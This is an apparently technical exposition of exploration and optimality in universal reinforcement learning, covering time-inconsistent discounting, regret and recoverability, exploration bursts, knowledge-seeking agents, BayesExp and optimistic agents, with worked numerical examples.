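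Time-inconsistent discounting can leave an agent with no reward at all. Lattimore and Hutter describe a single prize that the agent may collect once, worth 1/2 at step 1, 2/3 at step 2, 3/4 at step 3 and so on. An agent that always counts only the current step and the next one passes up 1/2 at step 1 for 2/3 at step 2, then passes up 2/3 for 3/4 at step 3, and keeps waiting forever. An agent with geometric discounting and $\gamma = 0.9$ collects 3/4 at step 3. Small inconsistencies, such as rounding errors, do little damage because the loss is at most the sum of the differences between successive lists of discount weights.

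An agent that knows it is inconsistent can treat its future selves as other players in a game and choose a plan that none of them would want to abandon. Such a plan exists under mild conditions, but there may be several. In the prize example, the agent could plan to collect at odd steps or at even steps, which give different rewards. Lattimore and Hutter see this as one more reason to use consistent weights.

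*Generalised Discount Functions applied to a Monte-Carlo AImu Implementation* (Lamont, Aslanides and colleagues, 2017) tested several discount schedules on an agent that knows its environment, so that only the discounting would matter. At each step the agent could take a reward of 4 or advance along a path whose sixth step gave 1,000. Taking the 4 returned it to the start of the path. Over 200 steps, always taking the small reward earned 792, while always following the path earned 33,000.

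The geometric agent took the small rewards for $\gamma \le 0.4$, followed the path for $\gamma \ge 0.6$ and wavered between the two at 0.5. A hyperbolic agent with $\kappa = 1.8$ planned at every step to take one more small reward and then start on the path, so it never started. The agent with power weights $k^{-1.01}$ took small rewards for about 100 steps, alternated for a while and then stayed on the path, earning a total reward of 15,412.

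Lamont and colleagues attribute the last result to a growing horizon, but the published settings don't support that. At step 1, the weights $k^{-1.01}$ make the first large reward worth about 164 and six small ones worth about 10, so an exact planner would follow the path from the beginning. The hyperbolic agent should not have procrastinated either, because over its ten-step planning window, starting at once was worth about 101 and its postponed plan about 90. The agent planned by sampling possible futures, and errors in this search, or a difference between the code and the published settings, probably explain the behaviour. A growing horizon can still cause such a switch. With a prize of 25 instead of 1,000, an exact planner with the same power weights would start by taking small rewards and switch to the path at around step 60.

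### Regret and recovery

Asymptotic optimality ignores the damage that an agent has already done, but regret counts it. Regret is the undiscounted reward that the agent has lost by step $m$ compared with the best policy for the true environment:

$$R_m(\pi,\mu) = \max_{\pi'}\, \mathbb{E}^{\pi'}_\mu\Big[\sum_{t=1}^{m} r_t\Big] - \mathbb{E}^{\pi}_\mu\Big[\sum_{t=1}^{m} r_t\Big]$$

An agent is usually said to be able to learn a class of environments if its regret grows more slowly than $m$, so that the loss per step goes to zero. For bandits with $k$ arms, the worst-case regret grows at least as fast as $\sqrt{km}$, which is still far below $m$.

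Hutter's heaven-and-hell example, in which the first action decides all later rewards, shows that sublinear regret is impossible in general. An agent that deterministically picks one of the two actions has regret 0 in one environment and $m$ in the other. If it flips a coin, its regret is $m/2$ in both.

The environment therefore has to let the agent make up for its mistakes. Leike, Lattimore and colleagues (2016), in *Thompson Sampling is Asymptotically Optimal in General Environments*, call an environment recoverable if

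$$\sup_{\pi}\Big|\,\mathbb{E}^{\pi^*_\mu}_\mu\big[V^*_\mu(h_{<t})\big] - \mathbb{E}^{\pi}_\mu\big[V^*_\mu(h_{<t})\big]\Big| \to 0$$

One agent follows the optimal policy from the start, while another follows any policy, however bad, and switches to the optimal one at step $t$. The difference between their expected values from step $t$ on must shrink to zero as $t$ grows. In the heaven-and-hell example, the difference is always 1.

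Recoverability is a much stricter condition under geometric discounting than it looks. Suppose the agent earns 1 per step at home and can wander off to a place from which it takes three steps without reward to return. For $\gamma = 0.9$, an agent at the far end has a value of 0.729 instead of 1. This difference of 0.271 is the same at every age, so the environment isn't recoverable. It would be recoverable only if the way home kept getting faster as the agent got older. A bandit is recoverable because a wrong pull doesn't change the rewards available later. With subgeometric weights, the difference in the first example is 0.015 at age 10,000 and keeps falling. Leike and colleagues note that every weakly communicating process with finitely many states is recoverable if the horizon grows without bound, even when the agent can't observe the state directly.

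Their theorem is that an agent which is asymptotically optimal in mean has sublinear regret in every recoverable environment, under some conditions on the discount function. The weights must be positive, they must never increase, and the horizon must become negligible compared with the agent's age. The agent's optimality in mean makes its value approach the best value still available to it, and recoverability makes that best value approach what any other agent could have by then. So from some step $t_0$ on, the agent's expected discounted shortfall stays below $\varepsilon$. A lemma turns this into a bound on the undiscounted regret per step, here slightly simplified:

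$$\frac{R_m}{m} \le \frac{t_0}{m} + \varepsilon + \frac{1+\varepsilon}{1-\varepsilon}\cdot\frac{H_m(\varepsilon)}{m}$$

If $t_0$ is 10,000, then with subgeometric weights, $\varepsilon = 0.01$ and a million steps, the three terms are 0.01, 0.01 and about 0.0094, so the regret is below 3% of the maximum. With power weights, the last term alone would be about 100, too large for the bound to limit the regret. An agent with such a long horizon may spend a fixed fraction of its life exploring. The theorem gives no value for $t_0$, so we can't use it to work out how soon the regret becomes small.

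The other conditions on the weights matter too, because if every even step had weight 0, an agent could pull the worst lever on all of them without lowering its value. The converse of the theorem is false, since an agent that pulls a bad lever at steps 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on has only logarithmic regret but is not optimal in mean.

Subgeometric weights satisfy both Hutter's condition and the conditions of the regret theorem. A Bayes agent that uses these weights and has a prior over ergodic processes only is therefore strongly asymptotically optimal and has sublinear regret. With power weights, the agent is still strongly asymptotically optimal in these processes, but the regret theorem does not apply.

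Without recoverability, even an agent that knows its environment can have linear regret. The earlier agent with $\gamma = 0.9$ prefers a safe 0.01 per step to a reward of 1 per step that starts after 44 unrewarded steps of effort. This choice is optimal for its discount function, but over a million steps it collects a total reward of 10,000, while an agent that made the effort would collect 999,956.

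## Exploration in bursts: Lattimore and Hutter's policy and BayesExp

Hutter made sure that a Bayes agent explores enough by excluding every environment with a trap. Another approach is to keep the full class of computable environments and change the agent so that it sometimes explores even when it expects to lose reward by doing so. Lattimore and Hutter built the first such agent, which works for deterministic environments and geometric discounting, in the paper that contains their impossibility results.

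### Random bursts

The agent has a list of all computable deterministic environments. At each step $n$ it does the following:

1. It takes as its model the first environment on the list that agrees with the whole history so far.
2. With probability $1/n$, it starts a burst of exploration that lasts about $\log n$ steps.
3. During a burst it chooses every action at random, with equal probabilities. Otherwise it takes the action that would be optimal if the model were true.

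The agent has no prior weights, but Lattimore and Hutter expect it to act much like AIXI between bursts if simpler environments come earlier on the list. They proved that for every $\gamma$ the agent is weakly asymptotically optimal with probability 1 in the class of all deterministic computable environments.

The first step of the proof is to show that the agent eventually settles on a final model $\nu$. Once the history contradicts an environment, it does so forever, and it never contradicts the true environment $\mu$. The agent therefore only moves down the list and never past $\mu$, so its model must eventually stop changing. The final model may still be wrong, but only about things the agent never sees.

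Suppose that acting on $\nu$ keeps losing value, so that the average gap does not go to zero. Then the share of steps where the gap exceeds some fixed size does not go to zero either. A burst starts at step $n$ with probability $1/n$, and over these steps the probabilities add up to infinity, so with probability 1 infinitely many bursts start at a step with a large gap. If the gap were large only at steps 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, the probabilities would add up to 2, and with probability 1 bursts would start at only finitely many of those steps, but the weak standard tolerates errors that rare.

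At a step with a large gap, there is a short plan that would expose the model. Consider the plan that is optimal in $\mu$ and the plan that is optimal in $\nu$. If both led to the percepts that $\nu$ predicts for a whole effective horizon, $\nu$ would value both plans almost correctly, and the plan it ranks higher could not be much worse than the other. So at least one of them must produce a percept that contradicts $\nu$. (The published lemma mentions only the plan that is optimal in $\mu$. That plan does not expose a model whose one mistake is to promise too much for some other action, but the model's own plan does.)

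With two actions, a random burst follows a given plan for $h$ steps with probability $2^{-h}$. Under geometric discounting, $h$ doesn't depend on the agent's age, while the bursts keep getting longer. From some age on, every burst is therefore long enough and has the same positive chance of producing a percept that contradicts $\nu$. Over infinitely many bursts, one produces such a percept with probability 1. But $\nu$ was the final model, which no percept ever contradicts, so the average gap must go to zero.

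It remains to check that the bursts themselves don't cost too much. With natural logarithms, the expected number of exploratory steps up to step $N$ is about

$$\sum_{n=1}^{N}\frac{\ln n}{n} \approx \frac{(\ln N)^2}{2}$$

This comes to about 11 of the first hundred steps, 42 of the first ten thousand and 95 of the first million, which contain about 14 bursts. If the agent draws its schedule in advance, its value is also lower in the steps just before a burst, because the value already includes the coming loss. With $\gamma = 0.9$ and a horizon of 44 steps, this adds about 630 steps, which keeps the total below 0.1% of the million.

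### How long the bursts take to find something

The agent loses little reward to exploration, but it can wait a long time between bursts. After a million steps, the probability that it reaches step $N$ without another burst is $1{,}000{,}000/N$, so it has a 50% chance of reaching step 2,000,000 without one. The average wait is infinite at every age, because these probabilities shrink too slowly for their sum to converge.

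The bursts themselves work well in the up-and-down environment where three downs in a row unlock the prize. A burst at step one million lasts about 13 steps, and 13 random actions include three consecutive downs with probability 62%. If the prize instead requires 44 particular actions in a row, bursts are too short until around step $10^{19}$, and even then a burst of exactly 44 steps succeeds about once in 18 trillion attempts.

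Lattimore and Hutter left several extensions open. They expected the theorem to hold, with suitably adjusted bursts, for horizons that grow no faster than the logarithm of the agent's age. This limit would exclude the subgeometric weights $e^{-\sqrt{k}}/\sqrt{k}$, whose horizon grows faster. They also noted that a deterministic policy can have the same guarantee if a suitably random fixed sequence replaces the coin flips.

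Random environments are harder because a single percept rarely refutes a model. A coin that lands heads ten times may still be fair, so the first environment that agrees with the history may be a very poor choice. A Bayesian mixture handles this well because it shifts weight gradually. Lattimore and Hutter believed that adding an exploration component like theirs would make AIXI weakly optimal, and that the proof "should not be too hard". Lattimore gave a proof in his 2013 thesis for an agent that explores in planned bursts instead of random ones.

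### Agents that want to know

To plan its exploration, an agent needs a measure of how much it can expect to learn. Orseau had proposed agents that seek only knowledge. According to *Universal Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2017), they differ from a Bayes agent only in the quantity they maximise. In *Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents*, Orseau presented his 2011 agent as halfway between Solomonoff induction and AIXI. It needs no rewards, and therefore no teacher to give them.

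An early version of the idea, the entropy-seeking agent, looks for percepts to which its mixture $\xi$ assigns low probability, by maximising the expected value of $-\log_2 \xi$ over the coming percepts. This works in deterministic environments, where a percept can surprise the agent only if the agent doesn't yet know which environment it is in. In a random environment, noise surprises it too. In the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's interview *Laurent Orseau on Artificial General Intelligence* (2013), Orseau said that such an agent might stare at a detuned television forever.

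Take the agent with two levers that gives lever B a 5% chance of being good, and add a television that shows a random black or white dot at each step. Every dot is worth 1 bit of entropy. The first pull of B is worth

$$-0.05\log_2 0.05 - 0.95\log_2 0.95 = 0.286 \text{ bits}$$

and later pulls are worth nothing. The entropy-seeking agent therefore watches television at every step and never learns about B.

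Orseau, Lattimore and Hutter (2013), in *Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents for Stochastic Environments*, fixed this with an agent that counts only what it learns about its environment. The uncertainty in its beliefs after a history $h$ is the entropy of the posterior weights:

$$\mathrm{Ent}(w(\cdot \mid h)) = -\sum_{\nu} w(\nu \mid h)\log_2 w(\nu \mid h)$$

The information gain between step $t$ and step $m$ is the fall in this entropy:

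$$\mathrm{IG}_{t:m} = \mathrm{Ent}(w(\cdot \mid h_{<t})) - \mathrm{Ent}(w(\cdot \mid h_{1:m}))$$

A particular gain can be negative. If some noisy evidence raises the agent's belief in the good lever from 5% to 50%, the entropy goes up from 0.286 bits to 1 bit. The expected gain under the mixture is never negative, because it equals

$$V^{\pi,m}_{\mathrm{IG}}(h_{<t}) = \sum_{\nu} w(\nu \mid h_{<t})\, \mathrm{KL}_m(\nu^\pi, \xi^\pi \mid h_{<t})$$

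Here $\mathrm{KL}_m$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the expected number of bits by which $\nu$, if true, out-predicts the mixture up to step $m$ while the agent follows $\pi$. It is zero when $\nu$ and the mixture make the same predictions. Every hypothesis models the dots as the same random process, so the television now has a value of zero, while the first pull of B still has a value of 0.286 bits.

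The information-seeking agent gives up nothing it wants by exploring, so it has no reason to stop while there is something to learn. According to *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking* (2015), both kinds of knowledge-seeker are strongly asymptotically optimal in the class of all deterministic computable environments. This doesn't conflict with the limits on deterministic policies, because "optimal" here refers to knowledge gained, not reward. Unlike AIXI, the information-seeking agent also learns what would happen if it took other actions.

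### BayesExp

Lattimore's agent, BayesExp, combines the information-seeking agent with the Bayes agent. It uses thresholds $\varepsilon_1, \varepsilon_2, \ldots$ that decrease to zero. At step $t$ it computes the largest expected information gain of any policy over the next $H_t(\varepsilon_t)$ steps. If this exceeds $\varepsilon_t$, the agent follows the information-seeking policy for all of those steps. Otherwise it takes one step as the Bayes agent and checks again.

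Let the thresholds be $\varepsilon_t = 1/\sqrt{t}$ and let $\gamma = 0.9$. In the original two-lever example, without the television, BayesExp at first pulls A like the Bayes agent. At step 13 the threshold falls below 0.286, and the agent begins a 13-step exploration phase. After one pull of B, it has nothing left to learn and no preference between the levers for the rest of the phase, so it may waste a few steps on the worse one.

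A dogmatic prior delays exploration under BayesExp but doesn't prevent it. Suppose the agent gives odds of 100 to 1 that pulling B leads to hell, and believes that B otherwise always gives a reward of 1. The expected information gain from one pull is 0.080 bits, and the exploration threshold drops below this at step 156. The agent then explores, even though its beliefs haven't changed.

In the three-step corridor, the Bayes agent gave up at step 8, when it assigned probability 1/33 to the door ever unlocking. Suppose BayesExp takes over at that point. Once the door has had time to unlock, a test is expected to yield at most about 0.196 bits of information, so the agent starts to explore at step 27. If the door unlocked at time 10, the agent gets through.

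If the door unlocks at time 50 instead, the agent takes much longer to find it. The exploration phase runs from step 27 to step 42, and its last test starts at step 40, because a later test covers more possible unlocking times. When that test fails, the belief drops to about $2^{-40}$, and another test is worth only $3.8 \times 10^{-11}$ bits. BayesExp still finds the door eventually, as the theory guarantees, but with this prior the threshold does not fall to that value until about step $7 \times 10^{20}$.

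### The theorem and its condition

In Leike's statement of the theorem, BayesExp is weakly asymptotically optimal in any countable class of stochastic environments if the horizon $H_t(\varepsilon)$ never shrinks as the agent ages and

$$\frac{H_t(\varepsilon_t)/\varepsilon_t}{t} \to 0$$

The condition keeps the exploration phases from taking up too much of the agent's time. Every phase up to step $t$ starts with an expected gain above $\varepsilon_t$, because the earlier thresholds were higher. The expected gains of all the phases sum to at most the entropy of the prior, since the agent cannot lose more uncertainty than it started with. The agent therefore expects at most $\mathrm{Ent}(w)/\varepsilon_t$ phases by step $t$, each lasting at most $H_t(\varepsilon_t)$ steps. If the true environment $\mu$ has prior weight $w(\mu)$, the expected number of phases in it can be larger by a factor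 of at most $1/w(\mu)$. That factor is constant, so the share of time spent exploring still goes to zero.

Cohen and colleagues explain BayesExp's success in the same way, and they specify a prior with finite entropy. The prior over unlocking times has an entropy of 2 bits. The usual universal prior, $2^{-K(\nu)}$, has infinite entropy because environments that differ only in a number $n$ each get a weight of at least about $1/(n \log^2 n)$. A steeper prior such as $2^{-2K(\nu)}$ has finite entropy and still gives every environment a positive weight.

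The table shows $H_t(\varepsilon_t)/\varepsilon_t$ as a multiple of the agent's age, which has to go to zero:

| Discount weights | Threshold $\varepsilon_t$ | Age 10,000 | Age 1,000,000 | Age 100,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $0.9^k$ | $1/\sqrt{t}$ | 0.44 | 0.066 | 0.0088 |
| $0.9^k$ | $1/t$ | 88 | 132 | 175 |
| $e^{-\sqrt{k}}/\sqrt{k}$ | $1/\sqrt{t}$ | 9.4 | 13.9 | 18.4 |
| $e^{-\sqrt{k}}/\sqrt{k}$ | $t^{-1/4}$ | 0.47 | 0.22 | 0.092 |

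For $\gamma = 0.9$ at age 10,000, the threshold is 0.01 and the horizon is 44 steps. Dividing the horizon by the threshold gives 4,400, and the ratio of that to the agent's age is 0.44. At age one million, the threshold is 0.001, the horizon is 66 steps and the ratio is 0.066. A threshold of $1/t$ falls too fast, because the agent would keep exploring for very small gains. With subgeometric weights, even $1/\sqrt{t}$ falls too fast, but $t^{-1/4}$ works. Leike notes that a slow enough schedule exists whenever the horizon becomes negligible compared with the agent's age. For the weights $1/(k(k+1))$ no schedule works, as expected from the limit on deterministic policies.

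The agent also has to act well when it isn't exploring, and here the information threshold does what on-policy convergence could not. If no policy offers more than $\varepsilon_t$ bits, then for every policy $\pi$

$$w(\mu \mid h_{<t})\,\mathrm{KL}(\mu^\pi, \xi^\pi \mid h_{<t}) \le \varepsilon_t$$

over the next horizon, because the left side is one term of a sum that has no negative terms. So the mixture predicts the results of every policy well, including policies that the agent has no intention of following. Suppose that at step one million the threshold is 0.001 and the agent gives the true environment a weight of 1/2. The divergence is then at most 0.002 bits for any policy. By Pinsker's inequality, which turns a small divergence into a small difference in probabilities, the mixture misjudges no policy's value by more than about 0.027. The Bayes-optimal plan is therefore within about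 0.055 of the best plan.

If the true environment has a weight of one in a million, the same threshold allows a divergence of 1,000 bits and guarantees nothing. But with probability 1, the weight of the true environment does not go to zero, while the threshold does, so the guarantee eventually becomes arbitrarily tight.

### A version that bounds the number of mistakes

Lattimore and Hutter (2014), in *Bayesian Reinforcement Learning with Exploration*, used the name BayesExp for a related algorithm with a finite bound on its errors. This algorithm needs a much smaller class, consisting of $K$ known environments, and uses geometric discounting.

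This version decides when to explore by comparing predictions rather than calculating information gain. At each step it considers the Bayes-optimal policy and the optimal policy of every environment it has not ruled out. If some environment's predictions under one of these policies differ enough from the mixture's, the agent follows that policy for a whole horizon. For each environment, the agent also keeps a running total of the squared differences between that environment's predictions and the mixture's, and it rules the environment out when the total gets too large. The mixture's predictions quickly approach those of the true environment, so the true environment's total stays small and, with high probability, the agent never rules it out.

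With values scaled to lie between 0 and 1, the theorem says that with probability at least $1-\delta$ the gap exceeds $\varepsilon$ in at most

$$\frac{416\,K\,d}{\varepsilon^2}\ln\frac{4K}{\delta^2}$$

steps over the agent's infinite life, where $d$ is the effective horizon for $\varepsilon/12$. For 10 environments, $\gamma = 0.9$, $\varepsilon = 0.1$ and $\delta = 0.05$, the horizon is 46 steps and the bound is about 185 million steps.

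That is a lot for ten environments. Lattimore and Hutter say better constants would roughly halve it, but its dependence on $K$, $\varepsilon$ and $\gamma$ is almost the best possible in the worst case. Their hard example has one action that always gives a reward of 1/2 and another that gives a reward of 1 with a probability slightly above or below 1/2. The environments differ in when this probability changes. The safe action reveals nothing, so the agent must resample the risky one in each of the $K$ periods, often enough to detect a tiny difference.

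The bound is much smaller for easier classes. For an agent that looks only one step ahead in a bandit problem with 10 arms, where the class specifies only which arm is best, the bound is about 30,000 errors if the other arms' average reward is 0.1 lower than the best arm's, and about 1,200 if it is 0.5 lower.

### What the repair gives up

The general BayesExp has no such bound. The 2014 bound grows slightly faster than linearly in $K$, so it gives no finite limit for an infinite class. Leike thinks that concrete convergence rates are likely impossible for a class as large as all computable environments. The door that unlocks at time 50 shows how slow convergence can be even in a simple environment.

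In *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and AIXI*, Leike and Hutter (2017) could not show that BayesExp is limit computable, because it relies on exactly optimal policies. To act exactly optimally, an agent must recognise when two actions have equal value, and successive approximations cannot settle that in general. The limit computable agent mentioned earlier is a variant of BayesExp that accepts nearly optimal policies, so it can ignore exact ties and still keep the weak guarantee.

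BayesExp is still not Bayes-optimal. At step 13 of the lever example, it explores although it expects to do better by staying with A. In the corridor at step 27, it values an immediate test at no more than 0.376, against 0.5 for staying home. By Orseau's theorem, a weakly optimal agent has to take some actions that it expects to be worse.

The losses can also be permanent. Orseau and colleagues proved that their information-seeking agent avoids actions that lead to inescapable traps, plausibly because an agent in a trap can learn nothing more. But this reason applies only if the agent has something else left to learn. In the dogmatic example it has nothing else to learn, so at step 156 BayesExp starts a phase in which it tests a threat that it considers 99% likely to be real. If the threat is real, the agent receives 0 at every step from then on, and its gap is zero.

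## Optimistic agents: acting on the best hypothesis not yet ruled out

BayesExp explores whatever it is uncertain about, even if what it learns could never raise its reward. Suppose it knows that one option is worth between 0.7 and 0.8 and another between 0 and 0.3. In an exploration phase it may well choose the second, because it has more to learn there. An optimistic agent would never choose it, since the second option is worse even in the best case. But an optimistic agent would try a third option worth between 0.2 and 0.85. A Bayes agent that considers all values in each range equally likely, and looks only one step ahead, would stay with the first.

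Optimism was already a common way to make agents explore in Markov decision processes. *Optimistic Agents are Asymptotically Optimal* (Sunehag and Hutter, 2012) applied it to arbitrary finite classes of environments. The intervals above come from *Rationality, Optimism and Guarantees in General Reinforcement Learning* (Sunehag and Hutter, 2015), which adds larger classes and a defence of optimism as rational.

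### The algorithm

The simplest version needs a finite class $\mathcal{M}$ of deterministic environments that includes the true one, $\mu$. Write $\mathcal{M}_t$ for the environments that agree with the history so far. The agent works as follows:

1. It finds the policy and the environment in $\mathcal{M}_t$ that together have the highest value:

$$(\pi^*, \nu^*) \in \arg\max_{\pi,\;\nu \in \mathcal{M}_t} V^\pi_\nu(h_{<t})$$

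2. It follows $\pi^*$ and discards every environment that a percept contradicts.
3. When a percept contradicts $\nu^*$ itself, it returns to the first step.

The optimistic agent has no prior weights and no exploration phases. Lattimore and Hutter's agent also acts on one environment that agrees with the history, but it picks the first on its list rather than the most optimistic one. That environment may wrongly make an untried action look worthless, so their agent needs random bursts of exploration to discover the mistake.

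The optimist doesn't need them, because the true environment always stays in $\mathcal{M}_t$. The value that $\nu^*$ promises is therefore at least the true optimal value. If no percept ever contradicts $\nu^*$, the agent receives exactly what $\nu^*$ promised:

$$V^{\pi^*}_\mu(h_{<t}) = V^{\pi^*}_{\nu^*}(h_{<t}) \ge V^*_\mu(h_{<t})$$

If the agent receives what its current hypothesis predicts, it is acting optimally. If it receives anything else, it eliminates a hypothesis, which can happen only finitely often in a finite class.

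The last hypothesis may still be false. An agent that gets the maximum reward from one lever may be wrong about all the others forever without losing any reward. An optimistic agent leaves an option untested only if no remaining hypothesis predicts more reward from it than the agent already expects to get.

The proof also requires time-consistent discounting. The hypothesis that had the highest predicted value when the agent chose it must still have the highest later, unless a percept has contradicted it. Otherwise the agent could keep changing plans without ever finishing one.

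### Two levers and a corridor

In the two-lever example with $\gamma = 0.9$, the highest achievable value is 1 in the environment where B is good and 0.5 in the other, so the optimistic agent pulls B at step 1.

If B is the good lever, the agent keeps pulling it, and its gap is zero from the start. If B is the bad lever, the reward of 0 rules out the hypothesis that B is good, and the agent pulls A from step 2 on. Its value at step 1 is $0.9 \times 0.5 = 0.45$, so its gap is 0.05 for one step.

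The Bayes agent with a 5% belief that B was the good lever never tried it, and BayesExp waited until step 13. The optimist would pull B at once even if the chance of success were one in a million, because it doesn't use probabilities to choose between hypotheses.

If the door in the three-step corridor unlocks at some time from 1 to 100 or never, the class has 101 environments. At step 1, the best hypothesis is that the door is already open, under which the trip is worth $0.9^3 = 0.729$, against 0.5 for staying home. The agent sets out, finds the door locked and is home again at step 4. The door may have unlocked in the meantime, so the trip is again worth 0.729 under the best hypothesis, and the agent sets out again. It tests the door at steps 1, 4, 7, 10 and so on. If the door unlocks at time 10, the test at step 10 succeeds, whereas the Bayes agent stays home forever after one failure.

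If the door never unlocks, the optimist makes 34 tests, the last at step 100. It is home at step 103 with only one hypothesis left, and it stays there. It has walked for 102 steps without reward and lost a total of 51.

In a seven-step corridor, even an open door would be worth only $0.9^7 = 0.478$. The optimist would stay home and never learn whether the door opens, but its gap would be zero.

### Counting the errors

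Suppose the agent's gap at step $t$ is larger than $\varepsilon$. If the next $H_t(\varepsilon)$ steps were consistent with its hypothesis, the agent would collect all the reward the hypothesis predicted for those steps, and at most a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the discount weight would lie beyond them. The gap would then be at most $\varepsilon$. So the agent must rule out its hypothesis within one effective horizon of any step where the gap exceeds $\varepsilon$.

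The true environment never drops out, so there are at most $|\mathcal{M}|-1$ contradictions. The gap therefore exceeds $\varepsilon$ in at most

$$(|\mathcal{M}|-1)\,\frac{\ln(1/\varepsilon)}{1-\gamma}$$

steps over the agent's infinite life. For $\gamma = 0.9$ and $\varepsilon = 0.01$, the fraction is $4.605/0.1$, or about 46 steps per contradiction. This slightly overestimates the horizon of 44 steps. With ten environments, the agent makes at most 414 errors. A tolerance of 0.001 raises the bound to about 620, and $\gamma = 0.99$ with the original tolerance raises it to about 4,100.

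(The original papers don't divide values by the remaining discount weight, so their values run from 0 to 10 for $\gamma = 0.9$, and a tolerance of 0.01 here is 0.1 there. The 2012 version of the bound also has $|\mathcal{M}|$ in place of $|\mathcal{M}|-1$.)

In the corridor with 101 environments, the bound is 4,605 errors. If the door never unlocks, the gap exceeds 0.01 at 100 steps.

The bound goes to infinity as $\varepsilon$ goes to zero, so Sunehag and Hutter prove separately that the gap is exactly zero from some step $T$ on, which is more than the strong standard requires. They give no upper bound on $T$, because a hypothesis may predict a slightly better reward in the distant future, and nothing contradicts it until then.

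The true environment only has to be deterministic and in the class. It need not repeat itself or let the agent recover from mistakes. Both papers assume geometric discounting. The argument for eventual optimality works for any time-consistent weights, including those with a growing horizon, but then the number of errors also depends on when the contradictions happen, since later ones can account for more errors.

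The bound grows in proportion to the number of environments, and in general no agent can avoid this. If only one of ten levers gives a reward, each failed pull rules out one environment, and a deterministic agent may fail nine times before finding the right lever.

But a single percept often eliminates many environments. Suppose each of 20 levers, independently of the others, always gives reward 1 or always gives reward 0. That makes 1,048,576 environments, and the bound for $\gamma = 0.9$ and $\varepsilon = 0.01$ is about 48 million errors. Sunehag and Hutter instead build environments from "laws" that each predict only part of what happens, such as "lever 7 gives reward 1". In this example, 40 laws generate the whole class, and each environment combines 20 of them. Every contradiction refutes at least one law, and the 20 true laws are never refuted, so there are at most 20 contradictions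 and 921 errors. The agent behaves exactly as before, but the bound is lower because it takes into account that a single reward of 0 from lever 7 rules out half the class.

This works only if the laws never contradict each other within an environment and together predict everything. Sunehag and Hutter think a practical general agent needs a class of this kind, with exponentially fewer laws than environments.

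### Random environments

In a random environment, a hypothesis can be badly wrong without any single percept contradicting it. The optimist therefore discards a hypothesis when it has become too unlikely compared with the best one. For a threshold $z$ between 0 and 1, it keeps $\nu$ only while

$$\frac{\nu(h_{<t})}{\max_{\tilde\nu \in \mathcal{M}} \tilde\nu(h_{<t})} > z$$

where $\nu(h_{<t})$ is the probability that $\nu$ gives to the observed percepts after the actions taken. The agent also chooses its favourite hypothesis anew at every step, because ordinary bad luck can make one hypothesis less attractive than another without eliminating it.

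This rule can eliminate the true environment. The probability that a given false hypothesis ever becomes $1/z$ times as likely as the true one is at most $z$, so the true environment is never eliminated with probability at least $1 - z(|\mathcal{M}|-1)$. In that case, the agent's gap goes to zero. The theorem requires geometric discounting and a finite class that contains the true environment. Its guarantee is close to strong asymptotic optimality, which requires success with probability 1. With $z = 0.001$, the probability of failure is at most 0.9% for ten environments, but for a thousand environments the guaranteed probability of success is only 0.1%.

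Suppose lever A always pays 1/2, while lever B pays 1 with probability 0.6 under the good hypothesis and 0.4 under the bad one, and otherwise pays 0. The optimistic agent starts with B. Each win multiplies the odds of the good hypothesis against the bad one by 1.5, and each loss divides them by 1.5. With $z = 0.01$, the agent gives up on the good hypothesis once it has seen 12 more losses than wins.

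If B is bad, this takes about 60 pulls on average, and the agent loses about 6 units of reward. If B is good, the agent has about a 0.8% chance of seeing 12 more losses than wins before it sees 12 more wins than losses. If the losses come first, it pulls A forever, with a gap of 0.1. A threshold of 0.0001 reduces this risk below 0.01%, but the agent then needs about 115 pulls to give up on a bad lever.

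Sunehag and Hutter do not prove a finite error bound for this agent. Lattimore, Hutter and Sunehag (2013), in *The Sample-Complexity of General Reinforcement Learning*, had already proved one for a different agent, MERL, which explores explicitly. MERL looks for the policy whose value differs most between the remaining environments. If the difference is large enough, it follows that policy for a whole horizon and compares the reward it gets with the environments' predictions. It eliminates an environment once the total error in that environment's predictions is too large.

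MERL's bound grows slightly faster than linearly with the number of environments, and Lattimore and colleagues show that no agent can do much better in general. The constants are so large that for ten environments, $\gamma = 0.9$, a tolerance of 0.1 and 95% confidence, the bound is over ten trillion errors, compared with 185 million for the later version of BayesExp.

Sunehag and Hutter object that MERL, like BayesExp, examines options that could not be worth choosing. They combine MERL's elimination rule with optimistic choice and show that the combined agent has essentially the same bound as MERL, but only when it looks one step ahead. They conjecture that this also holds for longer horizons.

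The guarantees extend to some infinite classes of environments, such as all Markov decision processes with a given number of states. The class must be compact, which here means that for any tolerance, finitely many of its environments can approximate all the others. An optimistic agent that considers only those finitely many environments comes within that tolerance of optimal. The class of all computable environments is not compact, and Lattimore and colleagues note that no agent has a finite error bound for it.

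### Adding hypotheses over time

An optimistic agent that considers infinitely many hypotheses at once may never stop exploring. Suppose the corridor's door could unlock at any time, with no upper limit, or never. Whenever the agent comes home, the history is still consistent with some hypothesis that the door has unlocked since the last test, and under that hypothesis walking the corridor again is worth 0.729. If the door never unlocks, the agent walks the corridor forever and receives nothing, while staying home would have been worth 0.5, so it fails to meet even the weak standard.

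Sunehag and Hutter therefore let the agent begin with a finite set of environments and add more from a list. The agent counts the steps at which its remaining hypotheses disagree about the value of its own plan. It adds the next environment only when this count is below a budget $N(t)$, which grows without limit over time. In the version with the best guarantee, it also keeps the total number of environments added within the budget.

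For deterministic environments, this agent is weakly asymptotically optimal in any countable class that contains the true environment, provided that

$$\frac{N(t)}{t} \to 0$$

That includes the class of all computable deterministic environments. The formal theorem covers only agents that look one step ahead, but Sunehag and Hutter explain how it extends to geometric discounting. Once the true environment is in the set, errors can occur only within one horizon before a hypothesis is contradicted or a new one is added. Each new hypothesis therefore accounts for at most two horizons of errors. With $N(t) = \sqrt{t}$, $\gamma = 0.9$ and a tolerance of 0.01, these errors take up at most about 9% of the first million steps and 0.9% of the first hundred million. These figures exclude the errors made before the true environment is added, but the number of those is fixed.

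In the corridor, suppose the agent starts with only "never unlocks" and adds one unlocking time at each square-numbered step, so time 1 at step 4, time 2 at step 9 and so on. This fixed schedule is simpler than the one in the theorem. At step 4 the agent tests the door, and a failure rules out every unlocking time up to 4, so the next three hypotheses are already ruled out when the agent adds them. It next sets out for the door at step 36, when it adds time 5, and then at step 1,444, when it adds time 37.

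| Agent, with $\gamma = 0.9$ | Starts its successful test if the door unlocks at time 10 | Same, if it unlocks at time 50 |
|---|---|---|
| Bayes agent | never | never |
| BayesExp, taking over at step 8 | step 27 | about step $7 \times 10^{20}$ |
| Optimist with all times up to 100 | step 10 | step 52 |
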